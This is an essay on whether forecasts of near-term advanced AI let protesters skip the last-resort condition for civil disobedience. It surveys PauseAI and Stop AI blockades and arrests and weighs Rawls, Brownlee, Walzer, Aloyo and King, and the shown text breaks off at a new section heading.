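# Short AI timelines and the last-resort test for disruptive protest

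## The dispute and the people in it

Civil disobedience is a conscientious breach of law by people who want to change a law or a policy. Those who defend it usually attach conditions, and a common one is that people turn to it only after lawful appeals have failed. Since 2024 small groups of activists, mainly in San Francisco, have blocked the doors of companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them argue that the technology may arrive before any legislature can act, so waiting for lawful appeals to fail would take too long. Other campaigners share this fear but refuse to break the law, and critics doubt that anyone can predict when advanced AI will arrive accurately enough to excuse breaking the law.

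### What counts as civil disobedience

The most widely accepted definition of civil disobedience comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* gives it as a "public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law" that aims to change laws or government policies. Rawls also expected protesters to warn the authorities in advance. Kimberley Brownlee's *Expert Report* (2023), written for a British Columbia court in the case of two climate activists, defines it more loosely as a conscientious and communicative breach of law that seeks change through deliberation rather than coercion or terror. Brownlee drops the advance warning because people who announce a blockade often cannot carry it out. She also leaves non-violence out of the definition and treats it as something that helps to justify the act.

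Rosa Parks disobeyed the bus ordinance she objected to, which is direct civil disobedience. Anti-war protesters who sit down in a government building break trespass law to protest against something else, which philosophers call indirect civil disobedience. Disobedience by opponents of AI is nearly always indirect. No statute orders a company to train a larger model, so they have no law to disobey directly, and they block a doorway instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most scholars accept indirect disobedience because people cannot directly disobey every policy they think unjust. In either case, courts punish the underlying offence, such as trespass or obstruction, because civil disobedience is not itself a crime in democratic societies.

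Most protest against AI breaks no law. In July 2026 hundreds of people gathered at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter 2026, *Photos*). Hunger strikes are a little harder to classify. Some theorists list them among the tactics of civil disobedience, and Gandhi thought some of them were coercive. But refusing food on a public pavement is not usually an offence, and the last-resort requirement applies only to protest that breaks the law.

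Nearly every account of disruptive protest excludes violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a man, and OpenAI said nobody was hurt (Dockery and Camino Gonzalez, 2026, *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested*). The two best-known protest groups, PauseAI and Stop AI, both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member.

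Under the last-resort requirement, people may break the law in protest only if they have tried lawful means (petitions, lobbying, voting, litigation, permitted demonstrations) or have good reason to think those means would fail. Rawls made it one of his conditions for justified civil disobedience, and Brownlee keeps it among hers for climate activists.

### Timelines and milestones

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, and a careful one gives probabilities by date rather than a single year. Activists often use the word more loosely to mean the time left until "AGI". The choice of milestone matters because forecasters use several, and AI may not reach them all at the same time.

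An automated coder is a system that could take over the programming work at an AI company. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is much broader. The journalist Farahn Morgan (2026) describes it as AI that matches human beings at most cognitive tasks. Stop AI uses a stricter definition, a system more intelligent and more economically productive than any one human in every domain. Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. An automated coder might be of little use to a hospital or a law firm, and a company might have AGI in its laboratory for some time before the wider economy changed. A forecast of an automated coder within two years is therefore not a forecast of AGI or transformative AI.

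Stop AI's proposal, an undated document whose latest dated quotation is from November 2024, conflates several milestones. Its section on the time remaining collects technology executives' predictions about AGI or AI "smarter than any human". Yet the group places its point of no return at the moment when AI becomes better than the best human researcher at inventing new AI. What would follow is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors and progress speeds up until it produces superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The group's point of no return is closer to an automated coder than to transformative AI, and predictions about AGI are not predictions of when it will arrive.

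### PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and it has since grown into an international movement with local chapters. It wants a global halt to frontier AI development "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". Holly Elmore leads a separate American organisation, PauseAI US.

PauseAI's code of conduct for protests requires each participant to pledge to refrain from physical and verbal aggression and to accept responsibility for complying with "all applicable local, regional, and national laws". Participants also agree to report breaches of the code and to follow police instructions that do not conflict with their own rights or safety. The code bans violence on the grounds that it would undermine the message, but it gives no reason for the duty to obey the law and makes no exception for emergencies. The same rule applies to a member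 who expects AGI in a year and one who expects it in 2060, so the question of whether breaking the law is a last resort does not arise for PauseAI's protesters.

Stop AI began with a dispute over this rule. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had both taken part in PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told the reporter Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. She described her own work as "democratic change through democratic means". That week it included a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress.

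The new group, Stop AI, started in 2024 with much larger demands. It calls on governments to ban AGI permanently and to destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It plans to draw 3.5% of the American population into peaceful protest and to spread the word through both traditional protests and civil disobedience. It takes the 3.5% threshold from research on campaigns to overthrow tyrannical governments. Changing technology policy is a different aim, and the group concedes that it cites the figure only to show what peaceful protest can do.

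The purpose of the blockades is less settled. According to the proposal, a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. A Stop AI organiser made a more modest case in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), a post announcing the date, time and place of a sit-in at OpenAI's gate. The organiser wrote that a few people at a gate could be a nuisance to the company and draw public attention, but that stopping development would take many communities acting together. The difference matters under Brownlee's definition, because a blockade that appeals to the public is communicative in the ordinary way, while one that tries to make the work physically impossible looks more like coercion. But the line between the two has never been clear. Martin Luther King, for example, thought that non-violent protest needed some coercive power as well as an appeal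 to conscience.

Stop AI has carried out more than one blockade. On 22 February 2025, members chained shut the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. The San Francisco District Attorney later announced that a jury had convicted one of the group, Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespass and other offences.

Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 amid internal disputes, according to Morgan, though the group has since said that it removed both founders that year. In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly struck the new interim leader, Matthew Hall, and, according to Hall, said he had given up on non-violence. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, a member warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies, and he disappeared. Hall still described Stop AI as "a nonviolent activist group" that month in KALW's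 *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025). The group's organisers have since talked less about extinction alone and more about surveillance, job losses and autonomous weapons.

These events have added to a separate argument about whether talk of short timelines is itself dangerous. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and longtime critic of both groups, told Goldman that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. Some of the unease comes from inside the movement. After Kirchner vanished, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, publicly asked activists to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027.

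### From the hunger strike to the arrests of November 2026

Reichstadter began his hunger strike on 1 September 2025, the month after he left Stop AI, so it was a personal action. He set up a folding chair and a chalkboard near an entrance to Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and took only vitamins and electrolytes. He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop their work immediately. He also wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the existential risk from AI and call for an end to AI development, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, started a similar protest outside Google DeepMind in London. Neither company responded. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down.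 The strike received a fair amount of press coverage, and neither Morgan nor Gazetteer SF reports an arrest over it.

The occupation of OpenAI's Washington office was a different kind of protest by different people. On 10 August 2026 more than 30 student activists entered the lobby of the building that houses the company's lobbying office, a few blocks from the White House. They unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs saying "OpenAI bought my Senator". After two hours police cleared the lobby and arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, according to the police record cited in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). The Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, an anti-AI campaign, organised the occupation. They demanded that elected officials "Dump Big Tech" and presented the occupation as one of a series of August actions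 in more than 20 states.

This was indirect civil disobedience on any ordinary reading, but AI timelines had little to do with it. Common Dreams (2026) records grievances about jobs, drinking water, data centres and the industry's spending on elections. One student organiser, Raya Gupta, said that failing to act now would put her generation's future in jeopardy, but the danger she described was the growing political power of billionaires. A protester who believes that a company has bought her senator has a reason to give up on lobbying however slowly AI advances, because her complaint is that the lawful channels are blocked, not that they are too slow.

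The speed of AI development was much more central to the protests on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, reports that the crowd outside the company's headquarters included AI researchers as well as local residents. More than 100 people came during the day, and police arrested four, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors, according to Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*. Some of the protesters wanted Anthropic and other companies to ban recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has itself written that this could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" (quoted in KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO*, 2026), which is close to the protesters' own premise. In New York, about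 30 people demonstrated outside Nasdaq the same day and police detained several, according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, which relays a Guardian report.

A new hunger strike began outside Anthropic later that month. Elliot Callender, who started it, wanted the company to give up recursive self-improvement and spend its money lobbying for a two-country AI treaty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. He also urged Californians to call their governor and ask for a legislative session on the subject, so at least one of the people most alarmed by the pace of AI still thought it was worth petitioning a legislature.

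### The urgency argument and the reply

Not all Stop AI members hold short timelines. The organiser who announced the 2024 sit-in thought that AGI within a year made "no sense", and justified the blockade largely by harms that OpenAI was already causing. But in the same post, the organiser told readers who did expect AGI that soon that it was time to act. The group also argues in its proposal that expecting AGI too early does little harm, while expecting it too late is a mistake that cannot be corrected.

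The urgency argument starts from the reason for requiring lawbreaking to be a last resort, which is that lawful steps might work. Some opponents of AI development believe that AI capable of catastrophic harm may arrive within a few years, and that legislation would come too late to prevent it. They conclude that the last-resort requirement no longer binds them, or that they have already met it, and that they may turn to non-violent lawbreaking now.

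Those who reject the argument reply that experts disagree about when such AI will arrive and whether it would be catastrophic. In their view, protesters who skip lawful steps because of one contested forecast burden other people, who may reasonably believe a different one. They add that if a sufficiently alarming prediction were enough, any movement that had one could exempt itself from the last-resort test. They see uncertainty about the date as a reason to press harder through lawful channels, which may also move faster than the protesters expect.

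## What the last-resort requirement asks for

### Rawls's condition

The best-known version of the last-resort requirement is about a paragraph in section 57 of Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where it is one of three conditions for justified civil disobedience. It requires that protesters have already made normal appeals to the majority in good faith, and that those appeals have failed. The other two conditions are that protesters target a substantial and clear injustice, and that groups with equally good claims coordinate so that they do not all break the law at once and undermine respect for it.

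In Rawls's examples of failed legal appeals, the existing parties have been indifferent to the minority's claims, legislators have ignored attempts at repeal, or legal demonstrations have achieved nothing. Because civil disobedience is a last resort, he adds, "we should be sure that it is necessary". That alone would be a very demanding test, since nobody can be sure that one more petition would fail, but Rawls relaxes it. He does not require protesters to exhaust legal means, because people can always repeat a normal appeal. It is enough that past actions have shown the majority to be "immovable or apathetic", so that protesters may reasonably think further attempts fruitless. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, other people's attempts count too, so a new group need not repeat every petition that an older one has seen rejected.

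All this evidence concerns the majority's attitude, and Rawls does not ask how long that attitude would take to change. A majority that would change its mind after ten years of lobbying is neither immovable nor apathetic, so appeals to it are not fruitless in Rawls's sense, even if the harm the protesters fear will arrive in five years.

When Rawls mentions time, he mostly assumes that protesters have had plenty of it. He describes the injustice as lasting "over an extended period of time", and he expects citizens to allow "a decent period of time" for ordinary appeals. He mentions a shortage of time only when he discusses conscientious refusal, in which someone declines to obey an order that she thinks is wrong. He accepts that she may have no time to put her case to the majority, and that a soldier need not carry out an evil command while he waits for an appeal to a higher authority. The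 soldier has a special reason not to wait, because by obeying he would do the wrong himself. This reason does not apply to a protester outside OpenAI, because nobody is ordering her to train a model. An engineer who works there is closer to the soldier's position, though refusing to do a job does not usually break the law.

### The exception for extreme cases

Rawls also calls his condition a presumption, so it holds unless something about the case defeats it. He says some cases may be "so extreme" that people have no duty to try legal opposition first. His example is a legislature that forbids the religion of a weak and defenceless minority. He writes that nobody could expect the minority's members to work for repeal through normal politics, and that even civil disobedience might be much too mild.

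Anyone who wants to apply this exception to AI needs to know what makes the case extreme. It might be the gravity of the wrong, since the ban destroys a basic liberty. It might be the clarity of the wrong, since anyone can see it by reading the statute. Or it might be the speed of the harm, since the sect's members must either stop worshipping or break the law while they petition for repeal.

Rawls's own explanation is that the majority has "already convicted itself" of unjust and hostile aims. By passing the statute, it has shown how it would receive lawful appeals, so the sect may skip them. This reason has little to do with speed. If the legislature passed the ban today but delayed its start for five years, the sect would have time to lobby, but the majority would be just as hostile and Rawls's reason would still apply.

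Suppose that a government has carelessly let a dam decay and engineers expect it to burst next week. The danger is grave and urgent, but it doesn't show that the government is hostile, and the religious example doesn't explain why the residents shouldn't ask the authorities for help. Most people would excuse a resident who broke into the control room and opened the sluices, because the break-in itself would prevent the flood, whereas an act of protest doesn't normally prevent the harm directly.

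Rawls's example therefore supports an exception for grave wrongs that also show that the majority will not listen. Opponents of AI can argue that the wrong they fear is grave, because human extinction would be worse than the loss of a religion. They have more trouble showing that the majority will not listen, because a legislature that has failed to regulate AI may be slow, distracted or unconvinced rather than openly hostile like the one Rawls describes. The wrong is also much harder to see than the one in his example. Rawls wanted to keep civil disobedience away from questions that depend on "theoretical and speculative beliefs" and a mass of statistics, because rational people disagree about them. He was writing about economic policy, but the danger from AI systems that do not yet exist is at least as hard to establish.

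Some critics think Rawls drew the line between injustice and bad policy in the wrong place. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 1987 that the distinction was flimsy, and he defended civil disobedience over international and climate policy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Rawls also offers the sect only as an example. He expects his conditions to fail in some situations and says that people could give other arguments for disobedience. That allows for an exception based on a deadline, but he doesn't argue for one.

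A more radical response to the condition is to deny that it applies. Rawls designed his theory for a "nearly just society", one that is mostly well ordered but still contains some serious injustices. Jubb (2019), in *Disaggregating Political Authority*, argues that very few existing societies meet Rawls's criteria, partly because the burdens of injustice fall so heavily on the poor. In a society that falls short, Rawls recognises no general duty to obey the law, and peaceful lawbreaking against injustice needs little defence. If Jubb is right, Rawls's last-resort condition does not apply to American protesters against AI, whatever their timelines.

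But Jubb does not think Rawls's theory gives a satisfactory answer here. He compares the African National Congress's campaign of sabotage against apartheid with the illegal resistance to Margaret Thatcher's poll tax in Britain. In his view, a theory on which a government has either full authority or none cannot judge both cases sensibly. He also allows that people with no duty to obey the law may still have a duty to avoid unnecessary harm. If so, even a protester who rejects the law's authority altogether would need a reason to block a doorway when a letter would work as well.

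### Exhaustion, futility and comparison

People use "last resort" for at least three different tests, and a deadline affects each differently. For example, a group might expect a dangerous AI system in two years and think Congress would need four years to pass a law against it.

The strictest reading, called exhaustion, requires people to try every lawful means before they break the law. The group would have to keep lobbying Congress and would still be lobbying when the system arrived. Even without a deadline, hardly anyone could pass this test, because a protester can always send another letter. The group could, however, claim to have satisfied it within a week by emailing every senator, filing a petition and holding a permitted rally. Eamon Aloyo, in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort* (2015), considers the same manoeuvre in the case of war, where a government could run through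 diplomacy and several rounds of sanctions in a few hours. He replies that this cannot be what the requirement means, since most of these measures need time to work. But if the test includes that time, a group with a two-year deadline would again still be trying lawful means when the system arrived.

Under Rawls's own test, futility, protesters may break the law once they can reasonably think further lawful attempts would be fruitless. A group facing a deadline passes if "fruitless" means that the attempts will not succeed in time, provided that its estimates of when the system will arrive and when Congress will act are both reasonable. It fails if the word means that they will never succeed, because it believes that Congress would act in four years. Some writers on war include a time limit in the requirement. Aloyo quotes the philosopher Larry May, who requires the least violent of the equally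 effective means, "time permitting". With a time limit, the result depends heavily on the group's two uncertain estimates. If the system took five years to arrive, or Congress acted in eighteen months, the same lobbying campaign would no longer be futile.

Under the comparison reading, people may use a harmful means only if no less harmful one is as likely to work. Thomas Hurka treats last resort in war this way in *Proportionality and Necessity*, as a rule against fighting for benefits that diplomacy or another less destructive means could have achieved. The handbook chapter *Last Resort and Proportionality* likewise equates last resort with the "least evil means of resistance". Courts also consider alternatives when they hear a necessity defence, though under stricter rules.

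Comparing the options means the group must also estimate its own blockade's chances. This is a problem for the urgency argument, because a blockade meant to persuade Congress depends on the same slow legislature as a petition. In an invented example, lobbying alone has a 40% chance of producing a law over ten years, and lobbying combined with blockades has a 50% chance. If the group has only two years, those chances might fall to 2% and 3%. The shorter deadline makes lobbying look hopeless, but it also cuts the benefit of breaking the law from ten percentage points to one. One point could still be worth having if the alternative is extinction, but the group would then be relying on the size of the danger, and the deadline would have weakened its case.

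The group has a stronger case if its blockade can work faster than legislation. A company can change its plans in days, so protest aimed at executives does not have to wait for Congress. But letters and permitted demonstrations reach the same executives just as quickly, so the group would have to show that blocking the door adds something. It would avoid this difficulty if the blockade physically stopped the work, as Stop AI proposes, rather than only drawing public attention.

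### Last resort in the ethics of war

Philosophers have debated last resort at much greater length in the ethics of war. That debate helps here because it deals with what can be lost by waiting.

The American political theorist Michael Walzer is usually cited for the objection to requiring that every alternative be exhausted. In a passage that Aloyo quotes from *Arguing About War*, Walzer says that a literal last resort "would make war morally impossible". He argues that a government can never reach "lastness", or never know that it has, because there is always something else to do. A reviewer in the Mises Review called this a very lenient interpretation of the condition, but added that Walzer had still judged the 2003 invasion of Iraq to be unjust.

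The two judgments are consistent. In an essay on that war, Walzer wrote that he had always resisted the argument that force is a last resort, because people often use the idea as an excuse. He still called the war unjust, because measures short of full-scale war could almost certainly have disarmed Iraq. So he rejects the demand to exhaust every alternative, but applies something close to a comparison between force and milder measures. An activist who quotes him on "lastness" has shown only that she need not try everything, and she still has to consider the milder measures that might work.

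Walzer also answered a version of the argument that time was running out. In 2003 the United States and its allies were containing Iraq with an embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones. In his 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he grants that the most plausible argument for invading was that containment was costly and risky and could not last indefinitely. A simple weighing of costs and benefits might then have favoured war. He rejects the argument because the weighing favoured war only on an optimistic estimate of the war's costs, and he thinks such optimism is morally wrong when other people bear the risk.

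Almost nobody bears a comparable risk from a sit-in. Walzer himself thinks the rules should relax as the means become milder. He would allow governments to use limited force against a dangerous regime more readily than war, because it lacks war's "unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences". If a no-fly zone deserves a more permissive standard than an invasion, a blocked doorway presumably deserves a much more permissive one than either. Protesters can fairly object when critics hold them to a standard that philosophers designed for war.

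Aloyo goes further and wants to remove last resort from just war theory. He points out that peaceful measures can kill people. In his example, war and economic sanctions are equally likely to achieve a just aim, but the sanctions would kill twice as many innocent people. A rule that puts peaceful means first would require the sanctions, which he thinks is plainly wrong. A rule that requires the less harmful option would require war instead. But he thinks that rule is already part of proportionality, the separate requirement to weigh the good a war would do against its harms, so last resort adds nothing.

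This argument does not apply to protest, because petitions and committee hearings do not kill anyone. Aloyo's argument about delay applies much better. He supposes that negotiators could have ended the Rwandan genocide in two weeks, and that an armed intervention would have killed half as many people as the killers did in those two weeks. Waiting for the talks would then have been wrong even if they had a reasonable chance of success. He adds that delay can also make a later intervention less effective, since a government that expects war may arm itself while sanctions are in place. Opponents of AI could similarly argue that delay lets companies grow richer and harder to regulate each year.

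The comparison with Rwanda is weaker than it looks because the killing there had already begun, so the harm from each week's delay was clear enough. A protester with a short timeline has to estimate both whether the harm will come and when. Aloyo does not think such uncertainty justifies the last-resort requirement. Walzer defended it by arguing that wars bring unpredictable horrors, and Aloyo replies that decision-makers should include those risks in their estimates as accurately as they can. That requires usable estimates, and experts disagree by decades about AI timelines.

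According to *The Condition of Last Resort*, most just-war theorists still accept the condition but interpret it differently. Aloyo may be right that the condition adds nothing once a government has compared the harms of war with the harms of the alternatives. But a sit-in does so little damage that harm can hardly be the main reason for trying a petition first.

### What the requirement protects

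Part of the reason for the last-resort requirement is fairness to other citizens. In a democracy, people accept decisions they dislike on the understanding that others will do the same. A group that breaks the law whenever it loses a vote benefits from other people's compliance without complying in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics have compared such protest to political "blackmail". Rawls also worries that if one minority may disobey, so may every other minority with an equally good case, and he warns that an injured group "is tempted to believe its claims as strong as those of any other". As Jubb explains, Rawls restricts civil disobedience partly so that citizens can trust one another not to exploit the system.

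This consideration is weaker when the majority has not decided anything. Congress has never voted on whether companies should build AGI, so a protester who blocks a laboratory is not overturning the result of a vote. Several democratic theorists defend civil disobedience because it can force a neglected subject on to the political agenda or expose the influence of powerful interests. But the lack of a vote also makes it harder to show that legal means are futile, because nobody can know that the majority can't be persuaded until someone has put the question to it.

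Lawful attempts also provide information. A campaigner who takes a draft bill to twenty legislators will learn which of them are hostile, which have never thought about the subject and which would help if someone answered a particular objection. Without such attempts, the belief that politics is hopeless is mostly a guess. A deadline makes this information less valuable, because an answer that comes after the harm is useless. The information still has some value, since many answers come quickly; a legislator can refuse a meeting within a week, for example. Activists can also learn from other people's attempts, as Rawls's reference to past actions allows.

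The requirement also limits the damage from mistakes. Rawls accepts that each person must decide for herself whether disobedience is justified, and that no court or legislature can settle the question for her. But she may not decide as she pleases. He compares her to a scientist, who has no final authority to obey but must still assess theories by the evidence and publicly recognised principles. Petitions and hearings give her opponents a chance to find errors in her case before her actions affect anyone else. If she has the date wrong, a petition does other people much less harm than a blockade, and a movement that has broken the law over a failed prediction may find it harder to get a hearing next time. But if she is right about the date, delay could be the worst mistake of all, and the last-resort requirement does not protect against it.

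Many philosophers now doubt that people have a general moral duty to obey the law, and they will find the argument from fairness less persuasive. The other two considerations do not depend on such a duty, so even someone who rejects it has reason to find out whether a letter would work, and to let another person check her reasoning, before she chains a door shut.

Even when time is short, these considerations give a protester reasons to start the legislative process, learn from the early responses, and make her case publicly before she breaks the law. They don't require her to wait for a four-year process to finish.

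### King on waiting

Activists tired of being told to be patient often turn to Martin Luther King's "Letter from Birmingham Jail". King wrote it in April 1963, after police arrested him for marching in defiance of a court injunction. Eight white Alabama clergymen had called the demonstrations "unwise and untimely" and urged Black residents to press their case in the courts and in negotiations. King replied that for Black Americans the word "wait" had almost always meant "never".

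According to Jubb, Rawls's last-resort condition did not bind King, because a country that systematically denied Black Americans their basic rights was far from just. King set himself a similar condition anyway. He wrote that a non-violent campaign has four basic steps: collecting the facts to determine whether there is injustice, negotiation, self-purification and direct action. By self-purification he meant preparing for direct action and its consequences. Volunteers attended workshops and asked themselves whether they could take a blow without hitting back and endure jail.

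The letter describes how the campaign went through these steps. In September 1962 Black leaders negotiated with Birmingham's merchants, who promised, among other things, to remove the humiliating racial signs from their shops. In return, the local movement agreed to stop demonstrating. The merchants took down only a few signs, and those soon came back. The organisers then planned direct action for the Easter shopping season, but postponed it until after the mayoral election in March. When Eugene "Bull" Connor, the segregationist commissioner in charge of the police, reached the run-off, they postponed it again because they did not want the demonstrations to distract voters from the election issues.

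So King was answering people who told him to wait after he had already negotiated, seen the other side break its promises and delayed twice for an election. He wrote that Black Americans had waited more than 340 years for their rights, and he listed injuries they were still suffering, so his argument did not depend on a forecast. A protester who breaks the law because of what AI may do in two years can share his anger at delay, but she cannot claim a similar record of failed negotiation unless she or someone else has already tried to negotiate. Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike, to which Anthropic did not respond, is a start, but it is a thin record compared with Birmingham's, since it involved one company and lasted 30 days.

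Other parts of the letter are more helpful to people with short timelines. King rejected the idea that time by itself cures injustice, and he thought defenders of the status quo had often used time better than its opponents. He wanted the demonstrations to create enough tension to make a city that had refused to negotiate do so, which means he saw direct action as a way to start talks and not only as something to try after they end. On this view, activists can petition and commit civil disobedience in the same month, as long as they have first made an honest attempt to negotiate.

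That attempt need not take long. In Birmingham, about seven months passed between the talks with the merchants and the campaign's first sit-ins, although local activists had already been challenging segregation there for years. Seven months would fit within all but the shortest AI timelines.

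## The argument from urgency, premise by premise

### How protesters state the argument

AI protesters seldom set out the urgency argument in full. Stop AI came closest in the press release for its October 2024 sit-in at OpenAI. An organiser republished the release with comments in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. The group put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99% and noted that some experts thought AGI could arrive that year. It cited a poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI, and accused OpenAI and the US government of ignoring the public's will. It also claimed that a few people at the gates could stop the technology.

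The release covers the danger, the date and the effect of a blockade. But it complains that the government will not listen, while the urgency argument requires that the government will act too late. The organiser also doubted that the poll meant much, because answering one takes little commitment and most Americans probably did not feel strongly yet. If so, lawful efforts to persuade them had hardly begun. One reader replied that a full case for disruption would have to explain how ordinary democratic channels get delayed or derailed. The organiser agreed but had no time to write that case.

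In *Why aren't we engaging in direct action (including civil disobedience)*, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum proposes a campaign modelled on the British climate movement, with tactics ranging from pickets and slow marches to roadblocks, office occupations and even sabotage of computing hardware. The user starts from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that superhuman AI, built under anything like current conditions, would most likely kill everyone. The campaign's aim is the pause of at least six months that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, had called for in an open letter. But the user gives no date for the danger and never claims that lawful means are too slow. The user argues that hardly anyone has tried direct action against AI and that it might work very well, which would be a reason to try it even before other means had been exhausted.

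In the Consistently Candid podcast episode *Should we be engaging in civil disobedience to protest AGI development?*, three of Stop AI's founders, Remmelt Ellen, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, discussed their tactics and explained why they want a permanent stop and not just a pause. That choice affects the urgency argument because a legislature will probably take longer to ban a technology permanently than to suspend work on it for six months.

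### The four premises

Put together from these texts, and with the gaps filled in, the argument has four premises:

1. AI companies are building systems that could do grave and wrongful harm.
2. Those systems may arrive by a certain date.
3. Lawful steps will probably not produce protection by that date.
4. Civil disobedience can help to produce protection by that date.

The harm and the date have to belong to the same event, and in Stop AI's case they do not. The organiser explained that failures in an AI system nobody can fully control would build up at some unknown rate, and that the risk of extinction would eventually pass 99%. Someone who believes this has a reason to oppose AGI, but no particular reason to skip a two-year campaign in Congress. To justify skipping it, she needs to know how likely a catastrophe is soon after the system arrives, and that figure is probably lower.

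Even sympathetic readers of *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* rejected the 99% figure. One praised the protesters but wished they would drop it, because natural allies in PauseAI would have to disown it. Another pointed out that failures in a semiconductor factory don't build up until everyone is dead, since people and machines notice errors and correct them. The organiser replied that a factory is limited in how dangerous it can become because it depends on human workers and a human economy, and that AGI able to maintain itself would not have this limit. The urgency argument doesn't need so high a figure, because most people would think a 5% chance of extinction grave enough. By claiming 99%, the group made its easiest premise harder to defend than necessary.

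The harm must also be wrongful. Brownlee requires a substantial injustice or a moral crisis that threatens fundamental needs, such as survival. She allows people to act before the catastrophe, because preventing it can require restraining conduct that is not yet catastrophic. She also uses the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's three signs that future generations will condemn a practice: the arguments against it are already well known, its supporters appeal to tradition or human nature instead of offering moral arguments, and they avoid facing the truth. AI development fits the first sign better than the others. Its supporters do offer moral arguments, such as faster medical research, and some of the companies discuss the dangers openly. Protesters can argue more simply that the harm is wrongful because the companies impose the risk on people who have never agreed to it.

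### Whether the requirement lapses or is already met

Protesters draw two conclusions from these premises. The stronger is that urgency cancels the last-resort requirement, so when a catastrophe is near enough, the people facing it need not ask whether a lawful alternative exists. The weaker is that the requirement still applies, but protesters have met it because they can reasonably judge that lawful steps will not work in time.

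The difference matters when the facts change. Suppose a strict AI bill unexpectedly passes both houses of Congress and needs only the president's signature. A protester who holds the weak conclusion has to reconsider, since a lawful route may work after all. One who holds the strong conclusion can carry on, because the danger is just as grave and near as before.

That makes the strong conclusion hard to defend. If lawful steps will come too late, the weak conclusion already permits the protest, and the strong one adds nothing. If lawful steps could work in time, the strong conclusion permits people to break the law unnecessarily. It would be useful only where there is no time even to consider the alternatives, as when someone sees a child drowning and jumps a fence. People who blockade AI companies usually have that time. Stop AI announced the day and hour of its sit-in beforehand, and a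 group that can plan a protest has time to check what Congress is doing. Rawls's exception for extreme cases doesn't support the strong conclusion either, because it depends on the majority's hostility, not on how little time is left.

### Brownlee on futility

The weak conclusion has a better defence, most of which comes from Brownlee. She accepts that people may break the law only if they have no reasonable legal alternative, and she counts an alternative as reasonable if it is not futile. She then distinguishes two ways an action can be futile.

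Brownlee calls an action absolutely futile if it could never achieve its purpose, such as standing on one's head to cure cancer. An action is relatively futile if it could work in principle but the crisis will keep outpacing it. Someone who throws one bucket of water at a time on a house fire may put it out after many hours, but by then the house will be gone. Brownlee thinks lawful politics can be relatively futile too. Voting and lobbying may gradually change a government's position on the climate, but the crisis may grow exponentially or become irreversible before they take effect.

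She does not insist on absolute futility because nobody in a democracy could ever show it. People can always vote, so lawful action always has some prospect of success, and a test of absolute futility would rule out even the civil disobedience that almost everyone now admires. Her example is the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. In her account, the court essentially told women that they could always vote. She replies that thousands of women and girls would have to carry unwanted pregnancies before the next election, and a later remedy would not help them.

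Relative futility adds the time limit that Rawls left out, but Brownlee keeps his concern with the majority's attitude. She describes the correct test as relative futility "in light of past and present apathy and immovability", and adds that small signs of political will need not change the verdict if the crisis is still outpacing them. She doesn't settle how the test applies to a legislature that ignored a danger for years and is no longer apathetic, but may be too late even though it is now working as fast as it can.

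She also thinks other people's failures count. If many buckets have not put out the fire, she writes, it would be "quixotic" to expect one more to make the difference. A first-time protester is therefore in the same position as a veteran. This helps a young group like Stop AI, whose members can point to PauseAI's demonstrations and meetings with Congress as well as their own efforts.

The claim is right about newcomers, but the bucket analogy is a poor argument for it, because enough people with buckets can save a house. Likewise, one more letter to a senator achieves almost nothing by itself, but ten thousand might achieve a good deal. One more person in a doorway also achieves almost nothing alone, so if small contributions didn't count, nobody would have a reason to join a blockade. Protesters need to show that all the lawful efforts together, including those they could still organise,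 are too slow.

In Brownlee's example, people can also see the fire and roughly how fast it is spreading, whereas protesters against AI have to rely on uncertain estimates of when the technology will arrive and when legislators will act.

### The leaking ship and the hostage

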